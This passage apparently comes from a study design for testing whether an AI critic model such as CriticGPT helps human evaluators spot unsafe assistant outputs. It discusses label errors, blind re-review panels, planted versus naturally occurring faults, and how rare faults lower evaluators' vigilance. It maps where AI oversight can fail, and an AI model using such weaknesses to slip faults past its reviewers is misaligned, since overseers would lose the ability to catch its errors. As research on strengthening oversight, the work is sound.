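A few such cases can reverse the result. Suppose that ten of the 100 clean cases in the example were really unsafe, and that evaluators flagged two of them without the critic and all ten with it. With the labels corrected, sensitivity would rise from 1.24 without the critic to 1.53 with it, whereas the original labels showed a slight fall. Such labelling errors are plausible, since CriticGPT found substantial problems in a fair number of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless".

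After the experiment, a fresh panel should re-examine the clean cases that evaluators flagged under any of the four versions, along with some that nobody flagged. The panel must not know which version the evaluators had read. If it re-examined only the cases that the critic's readers had flagged, it would correct only the errors that made the critic look worse.

Planted faults are known to be there, but they may not resemble real ones. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques by a wider margin on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. Engineers tend to plant the sort of leak that engineers think of, which may also make it easier for a critic model to find. The bank can include some faults from past assistants, analysed separately, but these may be easier to find than faults still present in deployed assistants, because somebody has already found them.

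Evaluators also behave differently when faults are rare. Patterson and Kunar write that people searching for rare targets stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Half of the bank's 200 cases are unsafe, so a manager who has just found faults in ten folders will expect another in the eleventh. Her criterion in the experiment may be a poor guide to her criterion at work, where nearly everything she reads is harmless. The bank could run part of the experiment with one unsafe case in 20, but an evaluator who judged 40 cases would then see only two unsafe ones. The bank would need about ten times as many evaluators to measure the hit rate equally well.
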